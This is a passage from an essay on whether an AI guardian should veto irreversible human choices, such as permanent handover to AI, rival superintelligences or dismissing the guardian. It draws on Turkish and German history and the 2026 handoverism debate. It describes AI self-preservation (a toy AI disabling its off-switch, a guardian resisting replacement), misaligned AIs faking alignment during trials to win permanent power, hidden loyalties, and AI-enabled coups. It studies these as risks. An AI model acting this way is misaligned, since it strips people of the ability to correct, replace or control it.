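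But voters kept choosing people the army disliked. Heirs of Menderes's party won 53 per cent of the vote in 1965. In the first election after the 1980 coup, the generals' favoured party came last of three. The generals had also required parties to win 10 per cent of the national vote to enter parliament. In 2002 this rule shut out all but two parties, so the AKP won about two thirds of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote. Its leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had once been a follower of Erbakan.

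The army warned against the AKP's choice for president in 2007. The party called an early election and raised its share of the vote to 47 per cent. After part of the army attempted a coup in 2016, Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and in 2017 voters narrowly approved a large increase in the president's powers. After fifty years of military protection, Turkey had much the sort of rule that the officers of 1960 said they were preventing. The army's interventions may have delayed this outcome, or helped to bring it about by making each party the army attacked look like the people's champion.

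### Militant democracy in Germany

Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had fled to the United States, made the general case for such protection in 1937. He argued that fascism was less a set of ideas than a technique for taking power, which used free speech, assembly and elections to destroy all three. He therefore wanted democracies to become "militant" by banning private armies and subversive parties and, if necessary, suspending some basic rights for a time. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had taken the opposite view in 1932, arguing that a democracy that defends itself by force against the majority has already stopped being a democracy.

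The Nazi takeover supports Loewenstein's argument less clearly than people often assume. Hitler's party never won more than 37 per cent of the vote in a free national election, and he became chancellor by appointment. The state already had the powers Loewenstein wanted. The government banned Hitler's storm troopers in April 1932, but the next chancellor lifted the ban in June.

West Germany's founders put party bans into the constitution. The federal government or either chamber of parliament may apply for a ban, but only the Federal Constitutional Court may grant one. A motion in the Bundestag, the lower chamber, calls this arrangement a lesson from Nazism. The court banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. A case against another far-right party, the NPD, collapsed in 2003 because the intelligence services had too many paid informers among the party's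 leaders.

In 2017 the court considered the NPD again and applied a test with three parts:

1. The party's aims must conflict with human dignity, democracy or the rule of law.
2. The party must be working towards those aims in a planned way.
3. There must be concrete and weighty signs that it could succeed.

The NPD met the first two conditions but was too weak to meet the third, so the court refused to ban it. This was a change from 1956, when the court held that a party's chances of success didn't matter. The new test allows extremist parties that are too weak to be a threat, but it also means that by the time a party is dangerous enough to ban, millions of people may support it.

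The Alternative for Germany (AfD) is a far-right party with up to 29 per cent support in national polls. DW's *German lawyers* (2026) describes a June report by the Society for Civil Rights, whose researchers examined 77,000 parliamentary documents and 2.9 million social media posts. They concluded that the party was "demonstrably unconstitutional", partly because it divides citizens by descent and threatens to prosecute politicians for their policies. In August, at least 1,051 jurists called for a case to ban the party, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). But DW reports that a court has for now stopped the domestic intelligence agency from labelling the AfD a confirmed extremist party, so the agency treats it only as a suspected one.

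Politicians have been slow to apply for a ban on the AfD. When the Bundestag last discussed one, in January 2025, only 124 of its 733 members wanted it. In a May 2026 poll reported in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported it. Chancellor Friedrich Merz says the legal hurdles are very high, and Bavaria's leader, Markus Söder, fears a ban would make the party a martyr. Two other politicians have suggested acting only against the party's most extreme wing, starting with the branches in four eastern states.

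The debate intensified after the AfD's success in the Saxony-Anhalt election in September. On 8 December, Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026) reported that ten of the sixteen states wanted an open-ended review of a possible ban, just as Ulrich Siegmund became the first AfD politician to head a state government. Abendzeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026) reported that other states warned against a ban case. Nobody has yet applied to the court for a ban.

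### Which faults a guardian would share

Algeria's generals had power and money to lose if the Front won, and Honduran legislators used an emergency to put one of their own in office. A superintelligence would need no salary, land or political career, but its duty could still give it a strong interest in staying in place. Because the person relied on its help, Heitzig and Potham's toy AI disabled the button that would destroy it. Even a protector that isn't greedy can confuse threats to itself with threats to what it protects. Many Turkish officers probably believed sincerely that the republic depended on the army, and so treated threats to the army's position as threats to the republic.

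A guardian should forecast much better than a general, because it could read everything a party had published and notice private plans that no journalist would find. But it would know less about how people would react to its own interference, since nobody has lived under such a power. Turkey's officers seem to have failed to predict how people would react to theirs.

Even an excellent forecaster has trouble proving that it was right to intervene. Suppose a guardian blocks fifty political movements because it gives each a 20 per cent chance of ending elections. About ten would have done so if its estimate is right, but only one if it has exaggerated the danger tenfold. Either way, people see fifty blocked movements and no lost elections. The guardian could publish its reasoning, but its opponents might reject it. Alice Weidel, one of the AfD's leaders, dismissed the Society for Civil Rights'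 report because the researchers had used an AI to analyse some of the statements, even though a person had checked the results.

A guardian can usually wait, so it could do better by acting later. It could let all fifty movements campaign and govern, and step in only when one tried to cancel an election. People could then count how often that happened, though they might have to endure some very bad governments in the meantime. Algeria's generals were less able to wait, because a hostile government might have dismissed them.

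The guardian would also be strong enough that it could probably prevent a civil war, the worst result of Algeria's intervention. That is a huge advantage, but it removes a restraint. German politicians hesitate to ban the AfD partly because they fear the reaction, and this makes them look for narrower measures. A guardian that could refuse people anything without suffering for it would have less reason to look for such measures.

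People could also eventually overrule most of the courts and armies that blocked their choices. Colombians could have called a constituent assembly, and Turkish voters gave the AKP more votes after the army's warning. If a guardian wrongly blocked a choice, nobody could overrule it. Its builders could copy Germany's division of powers and let it block a choice only after a human institution had applied to a separate human court and the court had agreed. That institution might hesitate for years, as Germany's have over seeking a ban on the AfD, but the guardian could wait as long as it could still undo the harm.

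## Handing power to AI permanently and by consent

People in the AI industry spent much of November 2026 arguing about one of the four test cases, handing AI final authority over humanity's direction. In mid-November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley told his followers that everyone thinking about AI should learn the word "handoverism". Within two weeks the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly rejected the idea of such a handover.

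According to a summary by the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Scott Alexander distinguishes two views that critics tend to confuse. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if that harms human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs, whose goals match those interests, might serve them best by being in control. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism, though it has a few defenders. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls humans "an intermediary step" towards the machines that will replace them.

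Handover also differs from giving AI a job, such as driving a car, in who sets the direction, for whose sake, and whether people can change their minds.

| Arrangement | Who sets humanity's direction | For whose sake | Can people take the power back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating a task | People | People's | Yes |
| Revocable handover | AI, while people agree | People's | Yes |
| Permanent handover | AI | People's | No |
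| Succession | AI | Not necessarily people's | No |

People who can dismiss an AI ruler still have the final say, so a revocable handover is a form of delegation, though a very large one. The difference between revocable and permanent handovers is missing from much of the public debate, but it matters more than any other to a guardian of humanity's future choices.

### The case for letting AI govern

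Alexander made his case in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*, which treats government as a service. People want safety, health and fair courts, and they put up with rulers to get them. If an aligned AI could supply these things better than any minister, letting it do so would serve people's own interests.

According to Mills, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others reason similarly that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. If the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, they argue, people should drive much less or not at all.

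The comparison is a better argument for delegation than for handover. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and a city can withdraw the car's licence after a bad year.

Alexander describes five versions of handover: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The first shares its name with the creed of the Turkish officers who repeatedly removed elected governments, which is a discouraging precedent. Teslo thinks he favours "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he writes, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

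Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Suppose that one in ten of the AIs that developers might build is fully aligned, and that a test passes every aligned one and 5 per cent of the others. Of 1,000 such AIs, 100 aligned ones and 45 others would pass, so an AI that passed would have only a 69 per cent chance of being aligned. If half of the AIs were aligned, the chance would be 95 per cent. A superintelligence might also recognise the test and behave as if it were aligned, so the test could pass much more than 5 per cent of unaligned AIs without anyone knowing.

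Teslo says concrete accounts of how handover would work in practice are hard to find. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the best-known people in AI safety, the most concrete so far.

### Consent, inevitability and limits

In her essay, Teslo reports that an employee of a large AI company told her rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everybody dying.

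She makes two objections. The first is about consent, since she can't see where most of humanity would get to agree to such a regime. The second is about self-determination. People under the AI would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided, and it is hard to say what democracy would mean there. A fair worldwide vote would fully answer the objection about consent but not the one about self-determination.

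She also worries that people would no longer be useful to one another. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), another essay against Alexander's "God", gives a small example of what this might be like. A friend of Zhou's asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to improve the record for finishing Pokémon Blue with the help of software tools. He had never attempted the game that way, and after a couple of days of typing requests he held the world record. A benevolent ruler could hand out such achievements without limit. This would be a serious loss for people who care about doing things themselves, but any AI that is better than people at everything would cause it, whether or not it governs them.

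Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI policy, attacked the belief that handing power to AI is inevitable. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adapted from a Harvard lecture, presents his own views, not OpenAI's. He told his audience that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people in the industry agree that this future is inevitable, but not that it is good.

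Ball replies that believers in the consensus have overestimated the pace. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is good evidence that AI displaces people more slowly than it gains ability, but weak evidence about how far that displacement will eventually go. Ball concedes that he could be wrong, and he thinks many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

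To keep people from permanently handing power to AI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence exceeds people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they published on 30 November, gives human empowerment as the reason both for these limits and for continuing to build AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the proposal's two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

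Altman and Brockman argue that alignment alone would not be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". Alexander could accept this without worry because he values control mainly for what it gets people, whereas Altman and Brockman value it for itself.

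The proposal has large gaps. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one broke it. OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. This measure is precise, but it doesn't show whether people can still follow what a model is doing, which is what OpenAI says the first limit should depend on.

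Effective limits would also rule out a guardian, so the statement is an argument against building one rather than advice on what it should permit. Such limits have one clear advantage as a present policy over both a guardian and a handover, because people who decide not to build a superintelligence this decade can still build one in the next.

### What Anthropic's leaders believe

Part of the dispute concerns Anthropic. Mills reported on 25 November that some of the company's employees agree among themselves that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She also mentions a slide from several years ago that describes the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control in public and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

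The report also collected Amodei's remarks. He told *The New York Times* in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has suggested that AI systems might lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

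Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that it is "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he opposes handing over government to AI but often favours automating particular tasks. He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, says he accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks.

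Most of those remarks fit his distinction, because running a laboratory or making a medical decision is a task. The remark about the economy fits badly, because much of a parliament's work is deciding who gets what. An AI that distributed a society's resources as it thought best would therefore be governing. But Amodei offered this only as one possible future, and said people's values could guide the distribution.

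Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Michael Parekh lists one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, as expecting a "handoff". Mowshowitz disagrees with Williams about Amodei. He finds that Amodei's denial matches every other public statement by Amodei that he knows of, and he doubts that the slide, which he traces to 2023, ever went through full corporate approval. He also thinks the criticism of Anthropic that the first report attributes to "top AI executives" is mostly a line that often comes from OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and staff, and Anthropic had sold its first public shares a week earlier, so neither company's statements are much evidence of what it would do with a superintelligence.

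Estimates of how many people favour handover are rough. Michael Parekh reports Teslo's guess that some version of the view is held by 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies, and by a larger share of people in core jobs inside them. Williams cites this as the share who support handover, but Teslo includes both people who welcome it and people who are resigned to it, like the employee who told her it was not what he wanted. Williams calls the idea extremely unpopular with the general public. If so, a vote to authorise it is a long way off.

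### Whether opponents have an alternative

Rejecting handover is easier than saying what should happen instead. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place, either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He thinks most company leaders know that people don't want handover but have no better plan, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will think of one.

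Mowshowitz discusses a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who proposes that people stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz likes the post but objects that the plan needs a limit on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows no good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's statement, published a few days before Mowshowitz's essay, has the same problem.

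The objection is strong against anyone who wants both superintelligence and human control. It doesn't show that handover would work, because handover also requires people to build an AI that is aligned and stays aligned. If they can't, handover would fail in the worst possible way, leaving a misaligned AI permanently in power.

Mowshowitz would presumably count a guardian as a partial handover of power. But a working guardian would remove the strongest motive for a complete handover. The employee in San Francisco accepted rule by AI because he feared extinction. If a guardian already protected people from extinction, they would have to want an AI ruler for its own merits.

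### A service that nobody can cancel

Suppose that after years of honest debate, a very large majority votes to let an AI govern the world permanently. The argument from service can explain why they might want an AI to govern them, but not why they would make the arrangement permanent. People who hire a surgeon or a builder keep the right to dismiss him, and they would think it odd if he asked them to give up that right because he was so good at his job.

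Being able to dismiss a provider makes the provider work harder and limits the damage if the customer has chosen badly. A fully aligned AI would work hard without the threat of dismissal, but people would still benefit from being able to dismiss it unless they were certain that they had chosen well.

A supporter of permanence can reply that people also dismiss good providers, so voters might remove an excellent AI because of a rumour or boredom, and suffer for it. This risk has to be weighed against the risk of being unable to remove a bad one.

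Suppose a good AI ruler makes life 1 unit a year better than human government would, and a bad one makes it *b* units a year worse. Let *p* be the probability that the ruler is good. A permanent grant of power lasts 1,000 years whether the ruler is good or bad. If the grant is revocable, people dismiss a bad ruler after 20 years, but they also sometimes dismiss a good one by mistake and so lose a share *m* of its benefits.

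- The permanent grant is worth 1,000*p* − 1,000*b*(1 − *p*).
- The revocable grant is worth 1,000*p*(1 − *m*) − 20*b*(1 − *p*).
- The permanent grant is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 980*b* / (980*b* + 1,000*m*).

| Share of a good ruler's benefits lost by mistake | Confidence needed if a bad ruler does as much harm as a good one does good | Confidence needed if it does ten times as much |
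|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 91 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 66 per cent | 95 per cent |

An AI with a 69 per cent chance of being aligned, like the one that passed the imaginary test, would deserve a permanent grant of power only if people would otherwise waste about 44 per cent of its benefits and the harm from a bad ruler would be no greater than the benefit from a good one. People would probably waste much less than that, because they could reappoint a good AI they had dismissed by mistake. And the harm from a bad superintelligent ruler could be far more than ten times the benefit from a good one.

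Permanence is also hard to reconcile with alignment. Suppose a later majority asked for its power back. A ruler that cared about people's self-government might return it, but then the handover would not have been permanent, and a revocable one would have given people the same thing more securely. If the ruler refused for people's own good, it would be ruling them against their will. Alexander's "God" could do either, because it may do whatever it sees fit.

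### A trial that people can end

The table's figures depend on people being able to dismiss a superintelligence, which is a strong assumption. If people could remove a bad ruler only half the time, the middle figure in the first column would fall from 91 to 83 per cent. If they could never remove one, they could dismiss only good rulers, so the figure would fall to zero and a grant that was revocable only on paper would be worse than an openly permanent one.

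Without a guardian, a superintelligent ruler could ignore a vote to dismiss it, so voters could have little confidence in a promised trial period. A guardian could keep the ruler less powerful than the guardian itself, and take away the ruler's control of the police and power stations if voters asked. It could also stop the ruler from influencing schools, the news and any campaign about the ruler's future.

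People could lose the ability to govern themselves even if nobody took it from them. If officials work for forty years, everyone with experience of running a government would have retired by forty years after the start of AI rule. To keep the ability, people would need to do some of the governing themselves, perhaps by leaving a few provinces under human government or by taking over completely for one year in every ten. The second option would mean worse government in those years if the AI was better at the job, but it would preserve the skill, which is also why navies still teach officers to navigate by the stars.

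A trial of AI rule should also lapse unless people renew it, as MacAskill recommends for major new institutions. If the AI needed a new majority to continue after each term, 55 per cent of voters could end its rule, whereas they would fail if dismissing it took two thirds of the votes.

People might want to make the arrangement permanent after a successful trial, even though good behaviour on probation is weak evidence that an AI is aligned. A misaligned AI that wanted permanent power would have good reason to govern well until it got it. If 90 per cent of misaligned AIs could do this, a flawless trial would raise the candidate's chance of being aligned from 69 per cent to only 71 per cent. Ruling out a permanent grant from the start would make the trial more informative, because the AI could not gain permanent power by behaving well. It might still wait for a chance to seize power, which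 is another reason to keep it weak.

### Refusing power that the guardian partly holds

The guardian should then let people choose government by AI but refuse to make that choice irrevocable, much as Mill's court would let a man serve a master but would not order him back if he left. This is the result wanted by anyone who thinks one generation has no right to end self-rule for later ones, and by anyone who accepts the calculation but doubts that people could reach the confidence it requires.

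Supporters of the handover would object that the guardian, in overruling almost all of humanity to block it, is itself an AI that nobody can remove. They could argue that if such authority is intolerable, people already live under it, and if it is tolerable, they may reasonably ask why they can't have a second such AI that would also cure their diseases.

The retort is partly right, but the new ruler would have far more authority than the guardian. The ruler would decide about taxes, courts, schools and war, while the guardian decides only whether people may permanently give up the power to decide these things. People would be much freer under the guardian because they could still change every rule but one.

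But that defence holds only while the veto stays narrow. If the guardian also blocked revocable AI government because people might grow dependent on it, the guardian would come much closer to supervising public life itself. If it blocks only permanent handovers of power, it stays as far as possible from the role it denies to others.

People might vote to hand power to the guardian itself, which would already have a record and would be the strongest candidate. This request would be the hardest to judge impartially, because the guardian would be deciding whether to increase its own power. If it had rejected every other AI ruler and then accepted the role, people would have reason to suspect that it had blocked the others to take power itself. Its builders could forbid it in advance to accept any power beyond its veto, however large the majority.

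Even a mild refusal would deprive the voters of something that matters. Two hostile powers might agree to live under a single AI only if neither could withdraw, and some people may long never to face another political decision. The guardian could partly meet both needs by enforcing a thirty-year term with no early dismissal. Enemies would have time to disarm and grow used to peace, and people tired of politics would not have to vote when the term ended. But the guardian could not give the voters power over people who were not yet born when they voted.

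How much the voters could know about what they were approving also matters. If a grant listed the AI's powers, people could judge each one, but a vote to let it arrange the world as it sees fit would approve whatever it later decided, as would a vote for a rival superintelligence. The open-ended grant, which Alexander seems to like best, is therefore the one to which people could least give informed consent.

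### Handover without a vote

Humanity may hand power to AI without ever voting on it. Mowshowitz quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that giving more of itself to AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades. Roon thinks organisations end up doing this whatever goal they start with. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports Altman's similar concern that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design.

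If governments and companies passed 3 per cent of their remaining decisions to AI every year, AI would be making 78 per cent of them after fifty years. Each step might be sensible, popular and easy to undo by itself, but undoing them all at once could be impossible, because by then the systems would depend on one another and few people would remember how anything worked.

A guardian would have to watch for this kind of drift as well as for formal proposals, and it could do so by measuring how much people had handed over. Apollo Research wants AI companies to tell governments how much of their AI development they have automated. A guardian could publish similar figures for courts, ministries and armies, and occasionally ask people to run one of them without AI help. If people could no longer do it, they would find out while someone could still teach them.

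## Building a rival superintelligence or dismissing the guardian

People could remove the guardian by building a superintelligence able to defeat it, or by dismissing it. Either choice would remove every other safeguard too, because they all depend on the guardian. A trial of AI government works only if the guardian is stronger than the AI and can end the trial. The guardian is also needed to keep exits open for towns that bind themselves, and to enforce the delay if the vote on constitution D is postponed.

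### One decision-maker at the top

The guardian would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that people would hardly notice because it enforced only a few background conditions, such as security. A guardian with a narrow veto would be a singleton of this kind.

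Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that separate powers can't, such as arms races or a wasteful rush to claim the resources of space. His main argument against it is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country among many is badly run, its people can emigrate, copy their neighbours or be freed by an invader. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these ways out, and Bostrom thinks it might last forever with good enough surveillance.

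A guardian could tolerate foolish constitutions, because people could still change them, but it could not tolerate even one stronger rival, because after losing to it the guardian could protect nothing. Even a rival built only to make its owners rich would have a reason to stop the guardian from interfering. If the two were evenly matched, the arms race would return. The danger also extends beyond Earth, since Bostrom would not count a world government as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

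Some people who discussed superintelligence online in 2026 thought it might forbid little except building others like it, and leave people free to live as they liked. The idea is attractive because, without a superintelligence to enforce it, D might be no more permanent than the Honduran term limit. But on Forethought's account of lock-in, millions of ordinary AIs might hold D in place, so a guardian that banned only rival superintelligences would leave a large gap.

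### A rival that a few people build in secret

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to seize a country. AIs that replaced soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader. Developers could hide a loyalty inside a system that appeared to serve everyone, and that system could pass the loyalty on if it helped to design later ones. The heads of an AI project could also keep the most capable system for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else could match. The report recommends training AIs to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access so that no single group has the best system to itself.

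Rulers who want obedient machines may not get them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that dictators usually choose loyal subordinates over able ones, because an able general is also best placed to overthrow them. He and Bruce Schneier argue that dictators can use AI to escape this problem, either by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them. Gunitsky has doubts, though, and retells a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a robot king kills everyone who might betray him and merges himself with his capital, until his own dreams start to conspire against him.

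Similarly, a comment on the coup report argues that people who attempt a coup with AI make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because they have to trust the AI to seize power for them and can't easily use other humans to keep it under control. The same could happen to a dozen people who secretly built a rival superintelligence to serve them.

Stopping such a project is the easiest part of the guardian's job to justify. Even people who would let humanity adopt D think the choice needs consent, and a conspiracy has only its members' consent. The practical problem is that the guardian would have to find the project before it succeeded, which means watching anyone with enough chips to attempt it.

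A small group with exclusive access to the world's most capable AI will probably build the first guardian, and might give it a hidden loyalty. Other people would then have strong reasons to want a rival superintelligence or a way to dismiss the guardian.

### A rival that most of humanity wants

Suppose 90 per cent of humanity votes openly for a second superintelligence. The guardian's response should depend partly on why they want one. If they want a ruler whose power nobody can take back, the guardian can refuse for the same reasons it refuses a permanent handover. But many voters may only want a better guardian. The first one might have a serious flaw that nobody noticed for fifty years, and a ban on all rivals would then keep that flaw in place even as it protected humanity.

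The guardian could let people build a successor under its supervision, keep it weak while they examined it, and hand over its duties once they were satisfied. This would be much safer than a contest between the two. However, the guardian would be judging whether its replacement was fit. It could act to protect itself without any vanity or greed, as Heitzig and Potham's toy AI did when it disabled the button that would destroy it. A guardian that believed it was the best protector available could find a fault in every candidate.

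Other voters might want two guardians, each able to stop the other from abusing its power. Nations have gained a good deal from dividing power this way. But a copy of the first guardian would probably share its mistakes, and a dispute between two very different guardians might become the worst war in history. The two could also agree to rule together, and people would have no more control over them than over a single guardian.

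### When the ban is itself an entrenched regime

A permanent ban on competitors closes off some of humanity's future choices in the same way as D, since machines enforce it against every later majority. If a political party outlawed its rivals forever, people would call it a dictatorship, even if it governed mildly. Many ruling parties have outlawed their opponents in the name of protecting the people. The ban also prevents people from gathering evidence that might count against it, because they can't find out whether a different guardian would do better if they aren't allowed to build one.

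Defenders usually reply that D removes nearly every political choice, while the ban on rivals removes only one. That is a large difference, and most people would much rather live under the ban, but it may shrink as building a rival becomes easier. If a rival now takes a data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and better chips and methods halve this figure every year, a rival would need about one megawatt after ten years and about one kilowatt after twenty, less than an electric kettle uses. The guardian could enforce the ban at first by inspecting a few dozen buildings, but would eventually have to watch every house.

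The guardian could avoid this by growing at the same pace, so that a machine that would have threatened it a year earlier no longer could. Boaz Barak's plan, which Mowshowitz discusses, relies on aligned AIs having a similar lead over misaligned ones. But the guardian would then move further ahead of humanity every year, making it harder for people to check its actions or manage without it.

The ban also covers humans becoming superintelligent themselves, which many people might want. One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence. If the guardian treats such a person as a rival, humans can never become its equals. In the 2026 discussions, one participant thought that delegating power differed from losing it permanently because humanity would still have a chance to become superintelligent at its own pace. The guardian could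 allow many people to enhance themselves slowly together, which would threaten it less than one person advancing quickly alone, but it would eventually have to decide whether to let them surpass it.

So the reply shows that the ban is much less harmful than D, but not that it is different in kind. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges human governments to impose a ban now instead of waiting for another warning. That ban would be different because later governments could repeal it. A guardian's ban can be equally open to correction only if people can dismiss the guardian.

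### Ross's puzzle and Suber's reply

Lawyers know a version of this problem. Most constitutions contain a clause about how to amend them, and people sometimes use the clause to amend the clause itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought this was logically impossible. With invented numbers, his argument runs:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of voters approve it.
2. Three quarters of voters approve a new clause, under which an amendment is valid if and only if half of them approve it.
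3. Therefore an amendment is valid if and only if half of voters approve it.

The argument is unsound because its conclusion contradicts its first premise. Having the old clause lapse when the new one begins does not solve this, because the new clause would then depend on a premise that is no longer true.

Ross decided that the new clause must get its authority from somewhere else. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, quotes the unwritten rule that Ross proposed. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the amending clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on indefinitely. Nobody can amend this rule, because no higher rule authorises the change.

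The philosopher Peter Suber accepts that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this makes it unlawful. He reports in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990) that 47 of the 50 American states had amended their amending clauses in this way, with little controversy among lawyers. He also thinks that no legal system could ever have started if, as Ross's view implies, every valid law had to follow from an earlier valid law. In Suber's view, law gets its authority from the people and officials who accept it, and they can accept a change even if it is logically contradictory.

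For the same reason, Suber thinks no law can make itself permanent. If later generations stop accepting a supposedly unchangeable clause, they can repeal it, and courts typically approve. He concludes that a legal system can function despite paradoxes but can't make any of its rules immutable.

This account of human law is convincing, but it would not apply to a guardian, whose machines would keep enforcing the ban after everyone had stopped accepting it. The guardian's builders could actually create the unchangeable rule above the constitution that Ross had to imagine. They would also have to decide whether to let people change it, since public acceptance would not affect the rule unless they wrote it into the guardian's duty.

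If humanity may dismiss the guardian by an ordinary vote, it can make any forbidden choice by dismissing the guardian first. But a ban on dismissing the guardian is itself an irreversible choice that somebody has already made for humanity, probably without a vote.

### How two steps defeat a high threshold

Suppose adopting D directly requires the support of 90 per cent of voters, but dismissing the guardian requires only 50 per cent. D's supporters will start by seeking the dismissal. Once the guardian has gone, a bare majority can adopt D, so the 90 per cent rule gives no protection.

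Raising the threshold for dismissal to 90 per cent is not enough if 60 per cent can change the dismissal rule. Supporters would then use 60 per cent to lower the threshold to 50 per cent, 50 per cent to dismiss the guardian and 50 per cent to adopt D. Each route is as hard as its hardest step, and people will choose the easiest route. The rule for changing the rules therefore needs the same protection as everything else. Suber describes a more elaborate technique, which he calls the see-saw method, in which reformers use one amending rule to change another, then use the second to change the first, alternating until they have the rules they want.

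Politicians have used such detours. Portugal's 1976 constitution listed principles that no amendment could touch, including collective ownership of the main means of production. In 1989 legislators removed that principle from the list. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* notes that the immediate aim of some revisions is to change the amendment rule. Albert (2013), in *Why Entrench Formal Amendment Rules?*, quotes John Burgess, who in 1891 called these rules "the most important part of a constitution". In a world with a guardian, the rule for dismissing it would matter at least as much.

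Voters could also dismiss the guardian even if most of them don't want D. If 30 per cent want D and another 25 per cent oppose D but dislike having a guardian, together they can dismiss it. A company or an army with enough computers could then build a superintelligence without asking anyone, and humanity could end up under a permanent regime that most people never wanted.

### Three rules for dismissal

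The builders could make the guardian's veto permanent, let a simple majority dismiss the guardian, or allow dismissal only through a slow procedure. That procedure might require the guardian to lose three votes held thirty years apart.

| Test case | Permanent veto | Dismissal by simple majority | Dismissal after three votes over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenching a regime | People may adopt the regime but never make it permanent | A bare majority can make it permanent after dismissing the guardian | A majority that lasts for decades can make it permanent |
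| Building a rival superintelligence | Never allowed | Anyone able to build one may do so soon after the vote | Possible after 60 years, with time to prepare other defences |
| Permanent handover to AI | Only a revocable version | Possible within one political campaign | Possible, but two new generations vote first |
| Eradicating a disease | Allowed, but people have no remedy if the guardian wrongly refuses | Allowed, with a quick remedy | Allowed, with a remedy after decades |

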